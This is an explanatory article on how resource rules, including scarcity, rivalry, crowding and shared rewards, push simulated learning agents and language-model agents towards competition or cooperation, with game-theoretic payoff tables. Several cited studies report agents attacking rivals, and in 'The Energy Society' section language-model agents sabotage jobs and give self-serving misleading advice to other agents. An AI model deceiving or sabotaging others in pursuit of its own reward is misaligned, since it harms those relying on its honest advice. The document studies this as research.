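# How resource rules make artificial agents compete or cooperate: scarce, depletable, crowded and shared rewards

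## Learning agents, rewards, and what counts as competing or cooperating

A multi-agent environment is a world, usually simulated, in which several artificial agents act at the same time and affect one another's results. Most of these worlds contain resources the agents need or collect, such as apples on a grid, energy that keeps a digital organism alive, or fish in a lake that exists only as text. The designer decides whether a resource disappears when an agent takes it, whether it grows back, whether it has room for only one agent, and whether one capture rewards several agents. These choices form the environment's resource rule, which determines what happens to a reward source when agents use it and which agents get the reward.

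Resource rules change what an agent gains by helping, ignoring or obstructing others, even if the agents themselves stay the same. In many experiments, but not all, scarce resources make agents compete and shareable ones make them cooperate. To explain why results differ, we need to be clear about what an agent is, what its training pushes it towards, and which behaviour counts as cooperation.

### Resources and rewards

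A resource is a thing in the environment, and a reward is a number that training or selection pushes an agent to increase. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses an apple-collecting game called Gathering. The resource is an apple, shown as a green pixel on a map, and a player receives a reward of 1 for picking it up.

A designer can easily change the incentives without changing the resource. For example, the apples could stay as they are while both players receive a reward whenever either one picks an apple. Wolfpack, a hunting game from the same paper, has a similar rule, since two wolves can both receive a reward when one prey is captured.

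### Three kinds of agent

A reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour by trial and error. It has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it changes that policy in the light of the rewards that follow. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

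Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 per step as their default, so a reward 100 steps away counted a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Their agents stored Q in a neural network and also took random actions, often at first and less often later, because an agent cannot find out what an action is worth without trying it.

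Most of the reinforcement learners in this field are independent learners, meaning that each learns from its own rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) shows that this works as ordinary single-agent learning if and only if the other agents' policies stay fixed. When all the agents learn at once, their policies change, so each agent's environment keeps changing too. According to *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), this often leads to greedy behaviour and mutual defection unless someone alters the rewards. Leibo and colleagues deliberately kept the changing environment because they wanted to know what social effects a given learning rule produces, and because real animals and people also live among others who are learning.

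In an evolved population, each individual carries a genome that encodes its behaviour. Individuals that do well leave more copies, and mutation supplies variants. The population can adapt this way even if no individual learns during its life, because some genomes become more common. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard equation for this process, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. Because selection depends on relative payoffs, harming a rival can help a genome spread in a small population even when the attacker gains nothing extra. A reinforcement learner has no such reason to attack unless the attack eventually raises its own reward.

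A language-model agent acts on a prompt in which a program describes the situation. The model answers with a choice, and the program carries it out. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), for example, each agent saw only its neighbours' last actions and payoffs. The experimenters labelled the actions with colours to make the model less likely to recognise a famous game and answer from memory. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) attributes such an agent's behaviour to statistical patterns from training combined with the incentives and context of the interaction.

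These agents usually do not learn during the experiment in the sense of changing their weights, but they can still adapt if the prompt includes a record of earlier rounds. The agents in *The Memory Curse* (2026) were given every player's past decisions and the probability, for instance 99%, that another round would follow. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this fast adaptation within an episode from slower learning that changes weights. The researchers built small sequence models that do both and had them play repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game described below. Half of the training episodes were against other learners and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, and the models were not told which they faced. They ended up cooperating. When the researchers identified the opponent at the start,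 or removed the fixed strategies from training, the models ended up defecting against each other. The payoffs were identical in all three cases, so incentives alone may not explain an outcome.

A language-model agent is also given a description of the resource rule, which can be false. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues led their agents to believe that using green energy would regenerate a shared stock, when it only slowed the loss. A reinforcement learner gets no description and learns from rewards that follow the real rule. A language model also may not respond to a change in payoffs. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) had models play two versions of a six-step game in which a player either passes or takes, and taking ends the game. Which model was playing mattered more than which version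 it played. GPT-5.1 was notably more cooperative. It always passed in one version, and in the other its rate of taking rose sharply only in the second half.

### Markov games

Researchers usually describe all of these worlds with a single model, the Markov game. Littman's 1994 paper, *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced it to reinforcement learning, where the existing mathematics allowed for only one adaptive agent.

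A Markov game has n agents and a set S of states. A state is a full snapshot of the world, including where every agent stands and which apples are on the map. Each agent i has a set Aᵢ of possible actions. At every step the agents act simultaneously, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) gives the probability of each next state s′. A reward function rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) pays agent i. In many versions an agent sees only part of the state, such as the squares in front of it, and its policy πᵢ chooses on that basis. Its long-term payoff from a starting state s₀ is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

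Vᵢ(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, a₁,ₜ, …, aₙ,ₜ) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Each agent has its own V, which depends on every agent's policy. Resource rules are part of both T and the reward functions. T determines whether a picked apple disappears and when it comes back, and the reward functions determine which agents are rewarded for it.

Markov games also fall into three families according to their reward functions. In a zero-sum game, the agents' rewards always add up to zero, so with two players one's gain is the other's loss. Littman studied this case with a small soccer game on a four-by-five grid, and noted that it rules out the study of cooperation. In a common-interest game, all agents receive the same reward. All other games are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents have some reason to help one another and some reason not to. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo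 and colleagues, 2023) uses the same division and places social dilemmas in the mixed-motive family.

Agents with a common interest can still get a poor result. Garrido-Merchán works through a game in which two agents share one payoff and each has three actions. The payoff is 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second, and 4 if both choose the third. It is −20 if one chooses the first and the other chooses the second, and 0 for any other mismatch. If the partner is still exploring at random, the first action averages −3.33, the second −4.67 and the third +1.33. Two independent learners that rely on these averages settle on the third action and get 4 instead of 10. This is a failure to coordinate rather than competition, because neither agent could gain from the other's loss.

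### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which all do better if all cooperate, yet each is tempted to defect or afraid not to. The simplest model has two players who each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Four letters name a player's possible payoffs:

- R, the reward when both cooperate
- P, the punishment when both defect
- S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector
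- T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator

The game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S. The first three conditions make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection, better than being exploited, and better than taking turns exploiting each other. The last condition gives a player a reason to defect. Theorists call T > R greed and P > S fear, but *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* stresses that these terms refer to payoff differences and imply no feeling in the player. If the two players have different payoffs, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) requires the conditions to hold for each player separately.

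Leibo and colleagues illustrate the three classic cases with these numbers:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, 4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. In Chicken, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but against a defector it does better to cooperate and get 1 than to defect and get 0. In Stag Hunt, a player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, so the only reason to defect is doubt that the other player will cooperate.

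Repeating the game can sustain cooperation because players can punish defection. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Garrido-Merchán shows that neither gains by deviating from this strategy as long as the discount factor γ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is one third with the numbers above. A player with no memory cannot carry out this threat. A reported rate of cooperation therefore depends on the discount factor and the agents' memory, as well as on the payoffs and the learning method, so experiments that differ in these respects are hard to compare.

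### From single choices to whole policies

An agent on a map has no single action that means "cooperate". It can step left, turn or stand still, and a step towards an apple might be part of peaceful collecting or of an ambush. Only its behaviour over many steps can show which. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperation and defection as properties of policies. They add that these properties come in degrees, that agents partly see what the others are starting to do and can react, and that each agent acts on incomplete information. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) adds that a selfish act brings an immediate reward, while its effect on the group takes longer to develop.

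A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game that has this structure at the level of policies. To define one, a researcher picks a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and sets two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither. The four payoffs are what an agent earns over the long term, so R is its payoff when both agents follow cooperative policies, T is its payoff when it follows a defecting policy against a cooperative one, and so on. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs satisfy the inequalities from at least one starting state. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) uses games of this type to test eight language models as agents.

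Researchers can't work out the four payoffs from the rules of a complicated world, so they estimate them by having agents play. Leibo and colleagues first trained some agents under conditions that produced low aggression and others under conditions that produced high aggression. They then drew policies from the two pools, matched them in every combination, ran an episode for each match and recorded the rewards in the corresponding cell of a two-by-two table, repeating this until the averages settled. In the resulting table, called an empirical payoff matrix, choosing a whole policy counts as a single move. Garrido-Merchán describes the dilemma as measured rather than assumed.

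*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) points out that the entries in such a matrix are averages from simulation and carry sampling error. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since n players with s strategies each produce sⁿ of them. The results depend, too, on which policies the researcher put in the pools. I think a more serious gap, at least for a learner, is that the matrix doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn.

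More seriously, the matrix leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. Gathering and Wolfpack both yielded Prisoner's Dilemma matrices, yet larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

### Peace and cooperation

Leibo and colleagues count a Gathering policy as cooperative when it rarely attacks, but this label covers situations that have little in common. Where apples return faster than one agent can collect them, an agent has no motive to attack and would behave in much the same way if it were alone on the map. Calling this cooperation is a stretch, even though there is no conflict.

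Biologists face the same ambiguity. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, call a behaviour cooperation only if it benefits another individual and natural selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. By this definition, an elephant isn't cooperating with the dung beetles that feed on its dung, because selection didn't favour producing dung for the beetles' benefit. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* first uses the word more broadly, for any behaviour that benefits someone else. The narrower sense is more useful for judging resource rules because it depends on why the behaviour arose. For trained agents, the question is whether training would have produced the same behaviour if it had not benefited the other agent.

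Watching agents is often not enough to tell whether they are competing or cooperating. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) gives the example of agents gathering pucks, which look to an observer as if they are working together, although from each agent's point of view they are not. An observer can also miss competition. Two agents that never attack each other but race for the same apple are competing, because whichever arrives first leaves the other with nothing.

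An empirical payoff matrix can help show whether agents that leave each other alone are cooperating. Several of the settings that Leibo and colleagues tried were not dilemmas. If a matrix shows neither greed nor fear, an agent gives up nothing by not attacking. If T is larger than R and the agents still leave each other alone, they are passing up a gain, which is much better evidence of cooperation.

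## The properties of a resource that decide the incentives

In worlds built around resources, greed and fear come largely from a few properties of the resource. Economists named most of these properties while thinking about parks, fisheries and armies. Everyday words tend not to distinguish between them. A "limited" resource might be in short supply, disappear with use, or have room for only a few agents at a time, and each of these gives agents different reasons to get in one another's way.

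### Properties that are easy to confuse

A resource is rival, or subtractable, when one agent's use leaves less for the others. It is scarce when the supply is smaller than what all the agents together would take. An apple on a map is always rival, because once one agent eats it, no other agent can. Whether apples are scarce depends on how many there are, how many agents want them and how many each agent can eat. Doubling the number of apples may end the scarcity, but each apple is still rival. A resource can also be in short supply without being rival. For example, a street lamp may be too dim for everyone on the street, but one person's use of the light doesn't reduce it for the others.

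Rivalry can come from consumption or from crowding. An agent that eats an apple removes it for good, while an agent that picks up a hammer keeps it from the others only until it puts the hammer down. Many resources, whether or not use depletes them, also have a capacity limit, which is the number of agents they can serve at once. Below that limit, an extra user does not make the others worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a lighthouse, which serves every ship equally well until the sea becomes congested. Taking turns can solve crowding, but it doesn't help when every use shrinks the resource, and then the agents have to take less.

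A renewable resource grows back, but it can still be scarce. The stock is the amount there now, and the flow is the amount that grows back in each period, which agents can take without shrinking the stock. If a lake gains ten fish a month and five agents each want three fish a month, together they want five more than the flow provides. In many worlds, the flow also depends on how much stock the agents leave behind.

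Whether "the resource" means the whole lake or a single fish also matters. Cole and McGinnis, in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, call the fishery perhaps the clearest example of a shared pool because a caught fish is so plainly separate from the fish still swimming. McKean, who studies common property, accordingly lists fish and fisheries as different types of good. She also counts any environmental sink, a place that absorbs waste, as a common pool "over time". One agent's smoke may leave plenty of clean air today, but years of smoke use up the air's capacity to absorb more.

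Finally, a shareable resource differs from a shared reward. A resource is shareable if several agents can use it and each receives its own reward for doing so. For example, a landmark is shareable if every agent that reaches it receives a reward. An agent that stays away gets nothing, and agents at the landmark can ignore one another. A reward is shared if an agent receives part of what other agents earn. If two agents both receive a reward whenever either one picks an apple, each gains from the other's success, even though the apple is gone once it is picked.

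### The fourfold table

Economists combine rivalry with a property called excludability. A resource is excludable when some agents can keep others away from it. Crossing the two properties gives four types of good:

| | Some agents can keep others away | Keeping others away is hard or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private goods: food, clothing, housing | Common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, groundwater |
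| Not rival | Club goods: cinemas, cable television | Public goods: national defence, street lighting |

Textbooks usually print the table without giving its origin, and they cite the economist Paul Samuelson on public goods in general. In 1954 he defined a "collective consumption good" as one where each person's use leads to "no subtractions from any other individual's consumption", which covers only rivalry. Cole and McGinnis credit Samuelson with both dimensions, but Desmarais-Tremblay argues convincingly in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* that Richard Musgrave deserves the credit for combining them. Musgrave published the definition with two criteria in 1969, and the first two-by-two table appeared in a 1973 textbook he wrote with his wife.

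James Buchanan described club goods in 1965. In 1977 the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom named common-pool resources and, according to Desmarais-Tremblay, were the first to put examples of goods in the cells. They also treated both properties as matters of degree.

Musgrave and Samuelson disagreed for years about whether exclusion or rivalry mattered more. Musgrave stressed exclusion, because people have little reason to pay for something they will get anyway. Samuelson replied that exclusion is often possible but wasteful. A toll collector could turn drivers away from an uncrowded road, but one more driver would not slow anyone down. By 1971 Musgrave had agreed that rivalry was more basic.

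Their argument also applies to artificial agents. Excludability determines whether an agent can guard a resource, and rivalry determines whether guarding it leaves more for that agent. A reinforcement learner that blocks the way to a non-rival landmark wastes its time unless it can get something in return for letting others in. In an evolved population, though, blocking might still help an agent, because selection depends on doing better than others.

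Excludability depends on the setting as well as the resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and governments prosecute theft. In a simulated world, the map and the available actions affect how easily an agent can keep others away from a resource. An apple at the end of a corridor is easier to guard than one in an open field, and removing the attack action makes both harder to guard.

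Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the table to environments for learning agents. In their own environment, Fruit Market, agents produce and trade fruit, which is a private good because it is rival and excludable. They note that this game is not a social dilemma. In another game, Commons Harvest, agents pick from a shared stock that they can destroy by overharvesting, which makes it a common-pool resource. Some agents learned to keep others out of parts of the map, in effect turning them into private property, and sustainable harvesting emerged more readily there.

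In a third game, Clean Up, some agents must clean an aquifer before food will grow. The clean aquifer is a public good but the food is rival, so a single environment can belong in more than one cell of the table. Research on learning agents often uses only the table's right-hand column. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026), for instance, sorts many dilemmas into commons, which selfish agents deplete, and public goods, to which they fail to contribute.

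### Anti-rival goods

Some goods become more valuable to each user as more agents use them. Steven Weber called them anti-rival goods in a 2004 book on open-source software. His main example, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Anti-Rivalness of Free Software*, is the operating system Linux. A signalling code among artificial agents would also be anti-rival, because it is useless to one agent alone and each new agent that understands it makes it more useful to the rest.

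*Antirival goods, network effects and the sharing economy* argues that being non-rival and being anti-rival are separate properties. Separating them seems more useful for describing simulated worlds than using a single scale from rival through non-rival to anti-rival. A meeting place might become more valuable with each agent that arrives and still have room for only four, so it would not fit well anywhere on that scale. A classification on the P2P Foundation's wiki uses such a scale. It gives anti-rival goods negative subtractability, and calls them network goods if they are excludable and symbiotic goods if they are not.

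According to the same paper, digital goods with both properties eliminate free-riding, in which an agent enjoys the benefit while leaving the work to others. This is too strong as a general rule. An agent may want everyone to use a signalling code but still prefer that another agent do the work of inventing it. It may also refuse to switch to the code until enough others have switched.

### Two agents under five rules

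A small example shows how these properties create incentives. Two agents each choose once, with the payoffs R, S, T and P defined earlier.

Start with one apple worth V, which vanishes when an agent takes it. Each agent can hold back or grab. Grabbing costs c, say the energy for a sprint, and beats an agent that holds back. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of getting the apple. The average payoffs are then:

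- R = V/2
- T = V − c
- S = 0
- P = V/2 − c

Greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) both equal V/2 − c, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma exactly when c is above 0 and below V/2. With V = 4 and c = 1, an agent gets 3 rather than 2 by grabbing when the other holds back, and 1 rather than 0 by grabbing when the other grabs. Both therefore grab and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both held back. If c rises to 3, the apple is as scarce and as rival as before, but neither agent has any reason to grab, because grabbing now yields 1 rather than 2 when the other holds back, and −1 rather than 0 when the other grabs.

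When the map has two apples and each agent can carry only one, both agents get an apple whether they grab or hold back. Grabbing only lowers an agent's payoff from 4 to 3. The apples are still rival, but the agents have no conflict over them.

This peace depends on how much each agent can carry. If an agent could carry both apples, grabbing while the other held back would earn it 8 − 1 = 7 and leave the other with nothing. If both grabbed, they would average 3 each. With R = 4, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma again, although the number of apples hasn't changed. Scarcity depends on how much the agents would take as well as how much is available.

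The third rule replaces the apples with a landmark that gives a reward of 4 to every agent that reaches it. Rushing still reduces an agent's reward by 1 and gains nothing, so the payoff matrix is identical to the one for two apples. An experimenter who watched only two agents could not tell from their payoffs whether the resource was plentiful or non-rival.

Adding a third agent would show the difference between the landmark and the apples. At the landmark, the third agent also gets 4 and nothing changes for the others. With two apples, if all three agents hold back, each has a two-thirds chance of an apple, worth 2.67 on average. If only one grabs, it is certain to get an apple and ends up with 3 after losing 1 point for grabbing. An agent also does better by grabbing if one or both of the others grab. But if all three grab, each averages 1.67, which is 1 point less than if they had all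 held back. A landmark with room for only two agents would create the same problem.

For the fourth rule, suppose two agents can open a heavy crate together for 4 each. Either agent can instead collect something worth 1 alone, which leaves a partner waiting at the crate with 0. The payoffs are R = 4, T = 1, S = 0 and P = 1. This is a Stag Hunt, because an agent loses by leaving a partner who shows up, but also loses by waiting for one who doesn't. If p is the probability that the partner comes, going to the crate yields 4p on average, so it is better than working alone when p is above one quarter. If the payoff for working alone rises from 1 to 3, p must be above three quarters. The crate is anti-rival here, since it is worth nothing to one agent and 4 to each of two, but the agents can still fail to cooperate.

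Under the last rule, agents take nothing, but each can give up 3 units of reward to do work, such as cleaning an aquifer, that gives 2 units to each agent, including itself. If both contribute, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one contributes, it gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the other gets 2. If neither does, both get 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma even though nothing runs out, and it remains one as long as contributing takes between 2 and 4 units. Below 2, an agent gains from contributing even if the other does nothing, and above 4, the work isn't worth doing even if both contribute.

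| Resource rule | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One apple | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Two apples, one per agent | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | No dilemma |
| Landmark that pays all who reach it | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | No dilemma |
| Crate that needs both agents | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | Stag Hunt |
| Contributions that benefit both | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

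Rivalry is neither necessary nor sufficient for a conflict of interest. Apples are rival, but two apples cause no conflict between two agents that can carry only one each. The benefit of a contribution is not rival, yet each agent is better off if the other contributes instead.

The cost of a public good can also change the incentives. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob and Sally can each help to pay for a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If one pays alone, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. Without a station, both get 0. The encyclopedia calls this a Prisoner's Dilemma, although it doesn't quite meet the stricter definition used earlier, because 2R equals T + S. One station is enough for both, so taking turns to pay works as well as splitting the bill. If the cost falls to 80, splitting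 it gives each of them 60, and paying alone gives the payer 20, which is better than having no station. The game then has the payoff order of Chicken, where each player hopes the other will pay but would rather pay alone than go without.

### When two resources give the same matrix

Each payoff for contributions is 1 less than the corresponding payoff for one apple. An agent therefore has the same reasons to defect in a single encounter under either rule, even though the apple is rival and the benefit of a contribution is not.

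The two cases differ as the group grows. When a third agent joins, agents that all hold back from the single apple average 1.33 each, down from 2 for a pair. Agents that all contribute get 3 each, up from 1, because each contribution now benefits one more agent. The group therefore gains more from cooperation, but each agent still loses a net 1 by contributing, so it is just as tempted to leave the work to others.

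In *The Role of Rivalry*, Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006) argue that researchers often confuse public-good games with common-pool games, and that the fundamental difference is the degree of rivalry. They had people play one game of each type. The best outcome for the group was the same in both, but the games had different Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices where no player gains by changing only their own choice. In an earlier version of the study, Maier-Rigaud and Apesteguia (2004) reported that play in both games began fairly close to the group's best outcome and then moved to that game's own equilibrium. The players were human, so artificial agents might behave differently, but the result shows that rivalry can change behaviour once players have more than two options.

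For learning agents, the type of good can also affect which remedies work. Johanson and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which some agents disliked earning less than others and so had a motive to punish those who took the most. This led to cooperation in Commons Harvest but not in Clean Up. Their explanation is that punishment can teach an agent to stop overharvesting, which is all that cooperation requires in Commons Harvest. In Clean Up, an agent has to learn to clean the aquifer, and punishing it for eating too much does little to teach it that.

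## Scarce items that disappear when taken

Scarcity can make agents hostile. If an item vanishes when one agent takes it and there are too few for everyone, each agent would do better with fewer rivals. The best-known evidence comes from Gathering, the apple-collecting game described earlier, in which agents learned to attack more when apples were scarcer. Later experiments with robots and language models have given mixed results, largely because a shortage alone is not enough to make an attack worthwhile.

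### Attacks in Gathering

Two agents move around a small map collecting apples, each worth a reward of 1. A picked apple disappears and returns after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the map for a set time. A hit earns no reward, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself while the other is gone.

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to reappear, which controls their scarcity, and how long a removed agent stayed off the map. They trained pairs of independent learners for 40 million steps, in 1,000-step episodes, then measured how often the agents fired relative to the time both were on the map.

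Agents fired their beams more when apples took longer to return and when removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training. When an agent's beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

Beam use is an imperfect measure of hostility. An agent loses only a step by firing, and an agent waiting for an apple to return has steps to spare, so some of the extra firing may have been idle. The payoffs are better evidence of conflict. Most of the settings that were social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, which involve both greed and fear. Greed is a motive to attack because an agent that attacks a peaceful rival can take all the apples. Agents also have reason to fear staying peaceful, since a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone on the map, while two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some.

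*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a plain-language account of the experiments, compares such agents to *homo economicus*, the self-interested, calculating person of economic theory. Researchers can calculate when an attack would be worthwhile for such an agent.

### When an attack pays

Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every 5 steps, however many there are. An attack takes 10 steps, during which the attacker picks nothing, and removes the rival for 25 steps. These numbers are invented, but they show why abundance matters:

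| Apples returning every 10 steps | Apples per step for each agent when both are present | Apples per step for one agent alone | Apples gained from 25 steps alone | Apples lost by attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 2 |

The attack is worthwhile when one apple appears every 10 steps. When three appear, it isn't, but it would be if removal lasted 50 steps, because the gain would double to 2.5 apples. When four appear, both agents are already picking as fast as they can, so an attack wouldn't be worthwhile however long removal lasted.

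An attacker also gives up apples now in return for more apples later, so whether attacking is worthwhile depends on its discount factor. With one apple every 10 steps and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the attacker gains the equivalent of about 1.0 immediate apple and gives up about 0.48. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gains about 0.16 and gives up about 0.33, so attacking is no longer worthwhile.

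Leibo and colleagues found that trained agents attacked more when they had higher discount factors, which give more weight to the future. But when apples were so abundant that a single agent couldn't keep up with them, even the most patient agents did not learn to attack.

Patience can undermine cooperation in Gathering because an agent that attacks gives up reward at first and benefits later. It has the opposite effect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a high enough discount factor lets players sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defection. The effect of patience therefore depends on whether attacking is later rewarded or punished.

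How often agents attack also depends on skill, because they have to learn to aim. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience attacked less. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because extra experience of the other agent helps more with dodging the beam than with hitting a moving target.

Fighting can also fail to pay because there is too little to win. In a model by de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, 10,000 players on a grid can cooperate, defect or fight. In a fight, both players stake part of their wealth and the winner takes the loser's stake. A player staking r₁ against r₂ wins with probability

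r₁ᵏ / (r₁ᵏ + r₂ᵏ)

where k sets how much a larger stake helps. When k is 1, neither player gains on average. For example, a player staking 3 against 1 has a three-quarters chance of winning 1 and a one-quarter chance of losing 3. When k is below 1, the player with the smaller stake comes out ahead on average.

In this model, cooperators produce most of the wealth, and fights only redistribute it. Fighters die out if players stake too small a share of their wealth. Above a critical share, fighters can survive alongside cooperators, and cooperation then persists under a stronger temptation to defect than it would without fighters.

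Scarcity leads to attacks in Gathering because the rules also give agents a weapon, keep removed rivals out long enough to make attacking worthwhile, and give agents no benefit from having rivals in the game. Other experiments change one or more of these conditions.

### A way to harm or exclude

Agents can compete for a scarce resource without being able to attack. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) gave five small language models a supply of energy, which they used whenever they generated text. The models earned energy by answering exam questions, called jobs, and harder questions earned them more. If several models solved the same job, they split the reward. A model that ran out of energy shut down unless another donated some.

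The normal version offered 12 jobs per round, and the scarcity version offered 6. The results were mixed, although the researchers expected the models to struggle with fewer jobs. When each model was told to maximise its own energy, the three smallest stayed active for all 30 rounds in both versions. In the scarcity version, one of the two larger models lasted 9.2 rounds on average instead of 14.0, while the other lasted 7.2 instead of 5.2.

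The number of times several models chose the same job rose from 12.8 to 17.2 per run. With only five runs per version and standard deviations of 4 to 5, this increase could be due to chance. Some models spent less energy choosing a job when the list was shorter, which may have offset part of the loss.

Calling this version scarce is a little misleading, because only the best-paid jobs were in short supply, with two per round. The six jobs in each round were enough for all five models, since each model could attempt only one.

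The models in the scarcity version also had no direct way to harm one another. In a separate experiment with 12 jobs and no shortage, a model could give up its turn and spend 10 energy to make one job worthless to everyone. Only one model did so, four times. Doing this took little energy, but the model lost the chance to earn anything that round, so sabotage was rarely worthwhile.

Models could also interfere without using up a turn, by giving bad advice. Before choosing jobs, they recommended actions to one another. Across the experiments, models told to maximise their own energy more often recommended the same job to several others and a different action for themselves. Hansen and colleagues regard this as a subtle sign of self-serving behaviour.

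Taking an item can be a way to harm a rival. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) reused Gathering and added a game with an apple and a pear, in which each agent prefers one of the fruits. A cooperative agent takes only the fruit it prefers, while a defecting agent takes both whenever the reward exceeds the penalty for moving.

In other environments, the layout of the map determines whether agents can keep rivals out. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine environments for studying social dilemmas, but Gathering is not among them. The closest is a version of Commons Harvest with two rooms of apples, although regrowth there also depends on how many apples remain nearby. Each room has one entrance, which an agent can defend with a beam. In another version, each room has two entrances, so two agents have to cooperate to keep their rivals out.

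The position of the resource matters too. In *Pros and cons of sociality across ecological niches*, Miletitch, Cambier and colleagues (2026) simulated two nests of 25 robots each, which collected food and brought it back. When two robots met, one could send the other a made-up word, and the exchange succeeded if the second robot already knew the word. The second robot could also refuse, which counted as an attack and drove the first back to its nest.

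"Social" robots started with a 90% chance of accepting an exchange, and "aggressive" robots with a 10% chance. A successful exchange made the two robots more willing to accept exchanges with each other in future. The robots could not tell which nest another robot came from.

Social robots usually did better at first, whether food was abundant or scarce. Aggressive robots kept attacking their own nestmates and sending them home, which left less time for exploring. Once nestmates shared a word, they stopped attacking one another but still drove outsiders away. After that, when one nest was social and the other aggressive, the aggressive robots could hold a territory. This helped them most when food was scarce and concentrated in small spots, which are easier to guard.

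When both nests were of the same type and scarce food was more spread out, aggression made little difference. Both types collected food faster than it returned, so the supply limited how much they could get.

The experiment shows when aggression benefits a robot, but it can't show that scarcity makes robots aggressive. The researchers set each robot's initial aggression, and after that only the exchanges of words changed it. The food supply could affect aggression only indirectly, by changing which robots met.

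Agents can also learn aggression from the agents they train with. Melting Pot, a set of test environments for groups of learning agents, includes a game called Territory: Open in which players earn rewards by painting walls in their own colour. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), players can divide the map peacefully or permanently destroy territory, making it useless to everyone.

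*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes an aggressive opponent for this game. The designers gave it only the game's normal rewards but trained it alongside agents that received an extra reward for firing. It learned to attack often and to try to claim other players' walls. The resource rule was unchanged, so its aggression came from its training partners.

### Language models that run out of food

A language model acts on a description of the situation, so its decision to attack may depend on the wording as well as the payoffs.

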